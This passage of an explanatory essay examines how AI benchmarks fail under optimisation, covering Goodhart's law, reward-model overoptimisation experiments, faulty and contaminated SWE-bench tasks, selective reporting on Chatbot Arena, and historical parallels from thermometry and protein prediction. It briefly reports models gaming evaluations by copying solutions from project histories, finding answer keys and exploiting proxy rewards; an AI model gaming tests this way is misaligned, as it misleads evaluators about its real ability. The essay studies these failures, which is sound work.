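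GPT-5.6 Sol did well on both of the first two versions of the ARC puzzles, but neither result showed how badly it would do in the unfamiliar games of the third version.

Agreement between benchmarks shows that a result isn't a quirk of one dataset, and it lets engineers predict how models will rank on similar new tests. But it can't show what the tests have in common, or whether that is what people wanted to improve.

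An experiment could settle more by comparing perhaps 20 leading models from several companies, trained with similar amounts of computing so that differences in size couldn't explain any agreement between tests. Independent teams would build at least three tests, in different formats, for each of several targets, such as mathematics, programming and honesty. Researchers would rank the models as released and again after equal training. They would then compare both rankings with an outcome that none of the test builders had used, such as how much correct work experts complete with each model's help. For honesty, the outcome might be how often each model hides mistakes that the researchers can verify independently.

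If the mathematics tests agreed with one another more than with the programming tests, despite their different formats, a separate mathematical ability would become much more plausible. If every test agreed equally well with every other, one general factor would explain the results better. If the tests agreed with one another but failed to predict the outcomes, there would be something relevant to those outcomes that none of them measured.

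With only 20 models, a single pair of tests would show little, because the tau between two unrelated rankings of that length typically differs from zero by about 0.16 by chance. The comparison would have to average over many pairs. The companies would also have to let the researchers train their models.

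## What happens when a poorly specified target is optimised

Companies train models to raise benchmark scores, and they often release whichever version scores best. A test that ranked models well before anyone competed on it may rank them badly afterwards. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975: statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) attributes the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to later writers.

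Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much worse a measure becomes when it is optimised. Optimising a score may still improve the target, but by less than the score suggests. It may also achieve nothing, or do harm. The outcome depends largely on the kind of errors in the score.

### A score as target plus error

A system's score can be written as

M = G + E

where M is the score, G is the system's real quality on the target, and E is everything else that affects the score, such as luck, badly written questions or practice with the format. Suppose that G and E vary independently from system to system, that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that E averages zero. Someone picks a system that scored u points above the average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that its expected lead on the target is

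u × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. If the two variances are equal, the expected lead is u/2. A system that someone picks for scoring 20 points above average will typically be only 10 points better on the target, because very high scorers tend to be both good and lucky.

This is disappointing but fairly harmless, because expected quality still rises with the score and the top scorer remains the best choice. Anyone who knows the variances can also correct for the effect by discounting every lead in proportion. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat for that reason. In practice, people know only part of Var(E). The standard error covers luck in the choice of items, but no formula gives the error that comes from using photographs of giraffes to represent all photographs.

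The score also becomes less informative near the top. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when G and E are normal, the correlation between score and target among the selected systems shrinks towards zero as the selection threshold rises, even though the target keeps improving. They call this the "benign" form of the law. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all systems but only 0.32 among those scoring more than two standard deviations above average. A leaderboard that reliably separates strong systems from weak ones can therefore still rank its top ten poorly.

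### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose instead that the target G and the error E are independent and normal with equal variance, and that a system's score is their sum. If the system scores 6 standard deviations of G above average, then G and E both being 3 above average is about 8,000 times as likely as G being average and E being 6 above, because two fairly large deviations are much more likely than one enormous one.

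If the probability of a large error instead falls off only as 1/E⁴, an error of 6 is 16 times rarer than an error of 3, but a target of 3 is still 90 times rarer than a target of 0. The high score is therefore more likely to come from an average system with a very large error. For a large score u, the expected lead on the target is about 4/u, which is 0.4 for a score of 10 and 0.2 for a score of 20. Beyond a certain score, choosing a higher scorer means getting a worse system on average.

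*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, the gain on the intended goal can still shrink to zero despite this penalty.

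These results mostly assume that the error is independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and construct a case in which the error is largest where the target is lowest. Raising the score then drives the target to its minimum. Something similar could happen if the weakest programmers had the most reason to fake their test results.

A score that runs from 0 to 100% can't have an infinitely long tail, but a model that finds the answer key can still get full marks whatever its ability. Similarly, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated cheating. Evaluators can use the mathematics to identify which errors to worry about, but learning how common those errors are requires empirical studies, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call for.

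### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the regressional mechanism, shown in the equation above, choosing a high score also means choosing a high error. Imagine 50 equally good models that can each solve about half of HumanEval, where the standard error is about 4 points. If luck affects each model independently, the winner will score about 9 points above its true level. It will probably lose most of that lead on a new set of problems. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this.

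In the extremal mechanism, the measure tracks the target over the usual range but not at the extremes. On ImageNet, for example, an extra point of accuracy came to indicate less improvement among the strongest systems, which had started to learn the labellers' habits. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than regressional error, because the measure looks sound until optimisation goes beyond the usual range.

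Causal failures happen when someone raises the score by changing something that was correlated with the target but didn't cause it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who drills pupils in taking tests. Similarly, a company can raise its model's benchmark score by training it on similar questions, even if the model learns nothing more about the subject.

The adversarial mechanism involves someone whose aims differ from those of the people who set the target. For example, the operators of a leaderboard want an accurate ranking, but a company that wants to be at the top might submit many versions of its model and publish only the best result.

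### Gao's experiment with a learned reward

Companies commonly train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers can use this setup to study Goodhart's law experimentally by varying how hard they optimise the proxy, but finding out what people actually think of the results takes a very large number of human judgments.

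Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of the people. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

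One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy likes best. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from where they started with a quantity called KL divergence, which for this method is

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

and found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of KL, α is how fast the score improves at first, and β is how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. The score rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and the gain there is 1. Choosing the best of 22,000 answers brings d to 3 and the gain down to 0.75. The proxy would rate these answers higher, although they are worse.

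The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself instead of choosing among its answers, also made the gold score rise and then fall. Its formula has ln(d) in place of d inside the brackets. Proxies held up better when they were larger or had more training data, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point didn't improve the best gold score it could reach for a given amount of movement.

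Under the normal model, the gold score should never have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained only on short and medium-length answers may learn that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They saw no adversarial effects, but thought their models were too weak to produce them and warned against extrapolating to more capable ones.

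The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but the gold model is itself only a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues say their study does not cover this second gap. Training on real human preferences may, if anything, turn out worse than the curve suggests.

In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reported the same kind of curve for training methods that use no separate reward model.

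### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more data made the proxy safer to optimise, but they did not find the rule relating the two. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out that rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a larger gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold score that could be reached by choosing among up to 8,192 answers.

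They also proved that, in a simplified model with normally distributed quality, the gain can grow no faster than roughly

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the trained model may move from its starting point. The experiments fitted this well, and the pattern survived when the team added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. The fit rules out growth in proportion to M or to its square root. It hardly distinguishes √(ln M) from ln M for the smallest proxy.

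If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. Doubling it would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. Collecting more judgments of the same kind is therefore a very slow way to make a proxy safe to optimise. The formula also implies that developers should increase K no faster than the logarithm of M, because any further optimisation relies on information the proxy doesn't contain.

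Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their rule with human judges or by training a model on the reward. The rule also applies to a proxy that differs from its target only because data is limited, so no value of M will help if the people supplying the judgments are judging the wrong thing.

### SWE-bench Verified

Software repair benchmarks show how several errors can build up in a test with an unusually clear purpose. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before programmers dealt with it, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything else.

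OpenAI found that many of the original problems were faulty. In 2024 it had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. This set soon became a standard way to compare models' programming ability. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the test were to blame. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or 82 problems:

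| Fault | Problems | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests too narrow | 49 | The tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 26 | The original programmers fixed three issues at once; the task describes one, but the tests cover all three |
| Other | 7 | Various |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed. The 82 known faulty problems make up 16% of the 500, but they matter much more for high scores than for middling ones. A model that scores 40% fails 300 problems, so the faulty ones could account for just over a quarter of its failures at most. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95, and the faulty problems could account for 82 of those.

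OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included that setting, recalled from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. Each could reproduce the original fix or task details word for word for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

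This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems during training, though it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. Contamination is especially damaging when items are faulty. If a test requires a function name that nobody could work out from the task, recalling the original solution may be the only way to pass, and a model that memorised it can outscore one that is better at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro.

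### What "broken" means in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, made by the company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, moved its public dashboard to the new test to get a clearer signal, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation of the test.

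An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither group examined the tasks the filter passed.

A score of 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks doesn't prove cheating, because some broken tasks can still be passed. OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests are too strict, its instructions are vague or misleading, or its tests are too lax. Lax tests make a score too high because they let incomplete fixes pass. The agents found lax tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers considered them the main fault in 9.4%.

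Excluding those tasks, 170 to 180 had faults that could make an honest model fail. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 to 36 of these. It could have correctly guessed what the original programmers had in mind, or remembered their solution. Evaluators also found models cheating on tests in 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

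*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's audit of all the tasks, which estimated that models can't solve 15 to 24% of them. This category is narrower than "broken", which may explain the lower figure.

The faulty tasks can't explain the whole rise in scores, however. If the engineers are right about all 249 broken tasks, the most pessimistic case is that the later model passed every one of them and the earlier model passed none. The later model would still have passed 338 of the 482 other tasks (70%), and the earlier one 170 (35%). So success on the apparently sound tasks at least roughly doubled. Contamination could explain some of that gain, but the audit doesn't show that models hadn't improved at programming.

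### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is designed to avoid fixed questions. Anyone can type in a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. New requests arrive every day, so nobody can memorise the test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the operators let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 private models over three months. The study found no private models from academic laboratories.

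Choosing the best of several scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the team submitted two identical copies of one of its own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about ±20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

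Real versions aren't identical, so the actual benefit is larger. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Part of the gain is legitimate, since a company that tests several versions may well find one that people prefer. The rest comes from choosing a version that scored well by luck, which a company that tests only one version can't do.

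The same companies also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the contest data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

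Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have a stake in the outcome, though other people can check much of the analysis against public data. They started investigating because the operators seemed to show one of Cohere's models to users less often than its rivals. In December 2024, the operators had published a policy promising to be consistent in how often models appeared, but Singh and colleagues say that large differences continued. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as letting people try unfinished models, but want the operators to limit the number of versions tested and publish every score.

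Even with these reforms, the votes would measure only what people like in a short exchange. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. A voter may not notice that a confident answer is wrong.

### Why earlier rankings survived

Researchers competed on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for years, but the rankings of models hardly changed when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both. This suggests that Goodhart's law is less destructive than it sounds, since so much competition should otherwise have made the rankings unreliable.

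The equation M = G + E helps explain why it didn't. A ranking depends on the differences between systems' scores, so an error that affects every system equally cancels out, however large it is. The image classifiers were trained on much the same data and tested on the same pictures. If reusing those pictures raised all their scores by a similar amount, the scores would be wrong but their order would stay the same.

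Competition distorts a ranking more when the error in the scores differs between competitors. A company that tests 27 versions of a model gets a larger boost to its score than one that tests a single version. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, the weaker of two families of models ranked higher because its developer could choose the best of several versions. Contamination has the same effect if one model has memorised more solutions than another, but it may distort the ranking less if every company has trained on much the same public code.

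The size of the boost also matters. An extra 20 points can move a model past four close rivals on the Arena, but not past one that leads by 150. So the evidence from ImageNet still gives some reason to trust large gaps between today's models, but much less reason to trust the order of the leading few, which is what companies advertise.

### Faults that a clearer goal would cure

The coding tests and the Arena went wrong in several ways, and better definitions would help with only some of them:

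| Fault | Example | Would a clearer goal cure it? | What else would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong target | Votes that reward a persuasive answer over a correct one | Largely, since it would show what the votes leave out | Comparing scores with results in real use |
| Bad items | Tests that require a function name the task never mentions | Only in part | Expert review of every item |
| Contamination | Models that can recite the original fix | No | New or private items |
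| Selective reporting | Publishing the best of 27 scores | No | Publishing every score |

Faulty test problems are the least obvious case of a poorly specified target. Programmers broadly agree on what it means to fix a bug, and OpenAI paid experts to check SWE-bench Verified before publishing it, yet dozens of faulty problems remained. OpenAI traces many of the faults in both benchmarks to their source material. Programmers wrote the original tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions, and never meant them to fairly assess someone who had seen only the bug report.

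But the clear goal made the audits possible. If an engineer sees a correct program fail because the test requires a function name that the task never mentioned, they can say the test is wrong, and most other engineers will agree. Reviewers of a "harmlessness" benchmark would often disagree. If a model loses marks for refusing to explain how a poison works, some reviewers will blame the model and others the item, and more careful reviewing won't settle who is right.

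## Must the goal be settled first, or can measuring help to find it?

People don't always have to settle such arguments before they start measuring. Scientists used thermometers for well over a century before they had a sound theory of heat, and they improved the instruments and the theory together. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes this process in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). If benchmarks can work the same way, researchers could begin with a rough idea of reasoning or alignment and sharpen it as they test.

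### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

A mercury thermometer shows the height of a column of mercury. Turning that height into a temperature takes a rule:

temperature = f(height)

Checking the rule by experiment would require knowing the true temperature at each height, which would require a thermometer that has already been checked. Chang calls this circularity the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws of nature).

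The circle mattered in practice because fluids expand differently. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, compares three thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

They agree at both ends because their makers marked them that way. In between, at most one can be right.

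In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, tested which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He expected the mixture to be halfway between the two temperatures, at 40 degrees on his scale. Mercury came closest at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that such mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. Both theories treated heat as a material substance, an idea that physicists later gave up. Waiting for theorists to choose a thermometer would have taken a long time and might have led to the wrong choice.

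### Fixed points and Regnault's test

Part of the solution was to find events that always happen at the same temperature. This can be checked without a working thermometer, by seeing whether the mercury in an unmarked tube returns to the same height each time the event happens.

Even the boiling point of water turned out to be an unreliable fixed point for thermometers. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo (2026) recounts that the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, when the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on where water boils. Air pressure explained some of the difference, but the manner of boiling seemed to matter too. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Scientists eventually got a steadier reference by putting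 the thermometer in the steam, at standard pressure, instead of in the water. Chang comments that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured."

Fixed points still leave the middle of the scale open. In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault stopped asking which fluid gave the true temperature and asked something he could test: do thermometers of the same kind agree with each other when their construction varies? If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, they can't both be right. These are his results at the hottest point of each comparison, as NYU's notes give them:

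| What differed between the two thermometers | Readings | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The glass around the mercury | 360.5°C and 354.0°C | 6.5°C |
| The density of the air in an air thermometer | 339.7°C and 339.4°C | 0.3°C |
| The gas (air or another gas) | 320.7°C and 317.7°C | 3.0°C |

Regnault chose air for everything above 100°C. He had to assume only that a real physical property has a single value in a given situation, so he needed no theory of heat.

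The test couldn't detect an error that all the instruments shared, so a batch of clocks that all lose five minutes a day would pass it. It could also have been inconclusive, if air and alcohol thermometers had each been consistent among themselves but the two types had disagreed. And Regnault hadn't fully avoided circularity, because his air thermometer contained mercury thermometers, which measured the temperature of the air in its connecting tubes. Those tubes held little air, though, so an error there hardly changed the final reading.

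Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from an unproven standard, use it to build a better one, and then correct the first. They gain confidence when different methods agree. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, several alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which works by electricity, and their readings converged at around −40°C. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based an absolute scale on the theory of heat engines, and his work with James Joule connected that scale to real gas thermometers. By then the instruments were good enough to be useful to the theory.

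Three features made this possible. The temperature of a bath stays steady, so people could test any number of instruments in it. The instruments' readings could differ, which exposed their faults. And anyone could recreate the conditions, once people had learned how to make steam properly.

Benchmarks sometimes meet these conditions. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test from the original recipe, they were in effect running Regnault's check. Accuracy failed the check, falling by more than ten points between two tests of supposedly the same kind, but the order of the systems passed. Bias may not have a single value to measure, since people use the word for more than one thing. Developers can also train their next model on a published test, whereas publishing a thermometer's design doesn't change the bath of hot oil it measures.

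### Where experiment supplies the answer

Predictions of protein structure could be checked against experiment, which is a firmer standard than agreement between tests. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and biologists wanted to compute that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Experimenters can determine the shape independently, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein.

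Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has compared predictions with such experiments every two years. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The organisers find proteins whose structure an experimental group has just solved but not made public, or is about to solve, so that developers can't train on the answers. They give out only the sequences. Research groups typically have three weeks to return a structure, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors score the predictions.

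The main score, GDT_TS, lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and checks how far apart the matching atoms are, using one atom per amino acid:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their experimental position, P₂ is the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with values of 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% scores about 84, their average. A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. Experiments have errors too, so the organisers expected even a perfect method to score only around 90.

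In 2018 the best predictions scored above 60 even for the hardest proteins. In 2020 they scored from about 95 for easy proteins to about 85 for hard ones, and above 90 for roughly two-thirds of the 96 targets. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the company DeepMind, produced nearly all of these results, and other groups outscored it on only four targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues called the result a solution to the classical protein-folding problem, at least for single proteins. Two of the system's developers, John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, received a Nobel Prize in 2024, which Freiesleben and Zezulka describe as the first for benchmark-driven research.

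At this level of accuracy, the assessors could no longer blame every mismatch on the prediction. For one protein, the best predictions fitted the experimental measurements better than the experimenters' own structure did. In seven others, the assessor examined 105 amino acids in regions where prediction and experiment differed. Of these, 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which may have pushed the protein out of its natural shape. Experimental structures could therefore be wrong too, and people could investigate a disagreement and sometimes find out which side was at fault.

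The contest's results also corrected a belief about how to reach the goal. In 2008 CASP added a category for refining rough predictions, on the theory that only physics-based methods would get the details right. AlphaFold 2 later got them right without that extra step.

Most proteins do their work in combination with other molecules, which the classical problem leaves out. CASP had tested protein complexes separately since 2014, and in 2022 it added RNA (a molecule related to DNA), drug-like molecules bound to proteins, and molecules that take several shapes. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report the results of the 2024 round:

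| Task | Result in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Single proteins | Almost no change since 2022, probably because experimental error leaves no room for more |
| Protein complexes | About 0.8 out of 1 for predicting which parts touch, after a huge gain in 2022 |
| RNA | Poor unless a related structure was known, with deep learning no better than older methods |
| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | Deep learning well ahead of older methods, but often short of experimental accuracy |
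| Molecules with several shapes | Generally poor without a known structure to start from, though there were few targets |

CASP's call for targets for its 2026 round mentions a plateau in some key areas. A plateau at the limit of experimental error needs a very different response from a plateau in RNA, and the organisers can tell the two apart because they know roughly how accurate the experiments are.

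### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Work on language understanding went differently. Researchers measured general language understanding with GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Soon after its release, models scored too high for it to measure further progress. Researchers then released a harder collection, SuperGLUE, and the same thing soon happened, but there was still no agreement that the models understood language.

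An English speaker can check most of the answers, so the main difficulty was deciding whether right answers showed understanding. Someone who thought a model understood could point to its score. A sceptic could reply that it had picked up patterns in the wording, like the programs that answered questions about pictures they had never been shown. In protein prediction, a sceptic can ask for another crystal structure to test the model against. Here nobody knew what to ask for, because the two sides hadn't agreed on anything that only a model with understanding would do outside the tests.

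Researchers did learn something from the two tests. Each time models passed, anyone who still denied that the models understood had to say what else they meant by "understand", much as chess programs had forced people to reconsider what chess showed about intelligence. This narrows the concept by elimination, but the process can go on indefinitely and doesn't show how much further there is to go.

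### When the score points the wrong way

A score may not show whether people have reached a goal, and Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, think it can also stop them from reaching it. They argue that a score favours whatever looks most like success, while the steps that lead to an ambitious goal often look nothing like it. They compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder as the fingers pull apart, so that one has to push them further in to get out.

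Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot. A program produced many such networks, kept the ones with the best scores, varied them and repeated the process. In one condition, the score was a constant minus the robot's straight-line distance from the goal when time ran out. In the other, which they call novelty search, the goal played no part in the score:

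novelty = average distance from the robot's end point to the k nearest end points of other robots

The other robots were those in the current population plus an archive of earlier ones that had ended up somewhere new. A third condition picked networks at random. Each had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 robots in a run:

| Condition | Runs that solved the medium maze | Runs that solved the hard maze |
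| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Search for novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Random selection | 21 | 4 |

(A later passage of the paper gives four instead of three.) On the medium maze, novelty search also needed about a third as many attempts as the search for the goal. On the hard maze, searching for the goal did no better than random selection. Novelty search also produced simulated two-legged robots that walked farther, 4.0 metres on average against 2.9, although it did not reward distance.

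One objection is that Lehman and Stanley drew these mazes to mislead a search that follows distance, with dead ends that lead close to the goal. They partly answered this in a second paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), by running each method ten times on each of 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search again solved significantly more of them, so the result doesn't depend on the two hand-drawn mazes. But no method reliably solved many mazes where the shortest route was longer than 80 steps.

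The random mazes don't answer a deeper form of the objection, because the score was still straight-line distance, which ignores walls. Suppose one robot stops in a dead end 2 metres from the goal, with 30 metres still to walk, and another stops 10 metres away with 12 to walk. The score ranks the first robot higher. A score based on walking distance would rank the second higher and would not be misleading. So the experiments show that a bad score can be worse than none, but not that goals are harmful. Lehman and Stanley could fairly reply that measuring walking distance requires a map, and that nobody has a map to an ambitious goal. This is close to Ngo's point about Darwin, and it seems right for goals like alignment.

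Ignoring the goal has its own difficulties, however. When the team removed two outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 runs out of 100, and the search for the goal in 2. Robots could now wander off, and the open space gave them endless new places to end up. Someone also had to decide that a robot's end point was what counted as new behaviour. When the team counted only its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 runs out of 40. The program also had to check whether each robot had reached the goal, so that it could stop when one did. Novelty search therefore needs no measure of progress, but it does need a way to recognise success. That is trivial for a maze, but people couldn't agree on how to recognise success in language understanding.

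CASP is also evidence against a general rule that pursuing a measured goal keeps people from reaching it. Researchers pursued one goal for 26 years, measured their progress in every round, and reached it for single proteins. GDT_TS probably helped by giving partial credit at several distance cutoffs. CASP also scored structures regardless of how they were produced, so DeepMind could replace its 2018 system with an entirely different one without penalty.

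### Signs that a goal is getting clearer

Anyone can replace a beaten test with a harder one without understanding the goal any better. These cases suggest some ways to tell whether people's understanding has also improved.

The most important condition is that something outside the test can show the test to be wrong. Protein researchers could check against experiments, and thermometer makers could compare instruments that worked on different principles. GLUE and SuperGLUE had neither kind of check. The ARC redesigns are in a similar position, because nobody has yet linked their scores to an outcome beyond the puzzles and games.

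A clear explanation of why the old test failed is also a good sign for the new one. Regnault could explain that a mercury thermometer's reading depended on its glass. Someone proposing a walking-distance score for the mazes could explain just as clearly that the old score ignored walls. Scores that are too high are a reason to replace a test, but they don't show what it was missing. Even a good explanation helps only if the builders of the next test act on it. OpenAI had explained in detail what was wrong with SWE-bench Verified, but the test it recommended instead turned out to have many of the same faults.

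Finally, older results should mostly keep their order. In Regnault's tables, every mercury thermometer rose whenever the air thermometer did, so they agreed on which of two baths was hotter. CASP still scores single proteins in the old way alongside the new tasks, so a method's success at one can't be mistaken for success at another. This sign is weaker than the others, since models might well keep their order from GLUE to SuperGLUE simply because bigger models do better at both. A reversal can also be an improvement if someone can explain it. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C, so the reading on a water thermometer falls over that range, and a better instrument has to contradict it there. The two robots in the maze switch ranks for the same kind of reason.

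Alignment auditing has made a start of this sort. The flaws that researchers plant in test models resemble manufactured fixed points, because the right answer is known in advance. But mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both fixed points were six degrees apart in the middle, and two auditing tools that find the same planted flaws could likewise differ on natural ones. Regnault's method suggests an experiment that doesn't require a theory of alignment. Researchers could plant the same flaw in several ways, with different training data and in different models, and see whether a tool's success rate stays the same. If the rate changes, it depends partly on how they planted the flaw, as the mercury readings depended on the glass. A tool whose rate stays the same has passed the test that the air thermometer passed, but it still needs checking against flaws discovered by other means.
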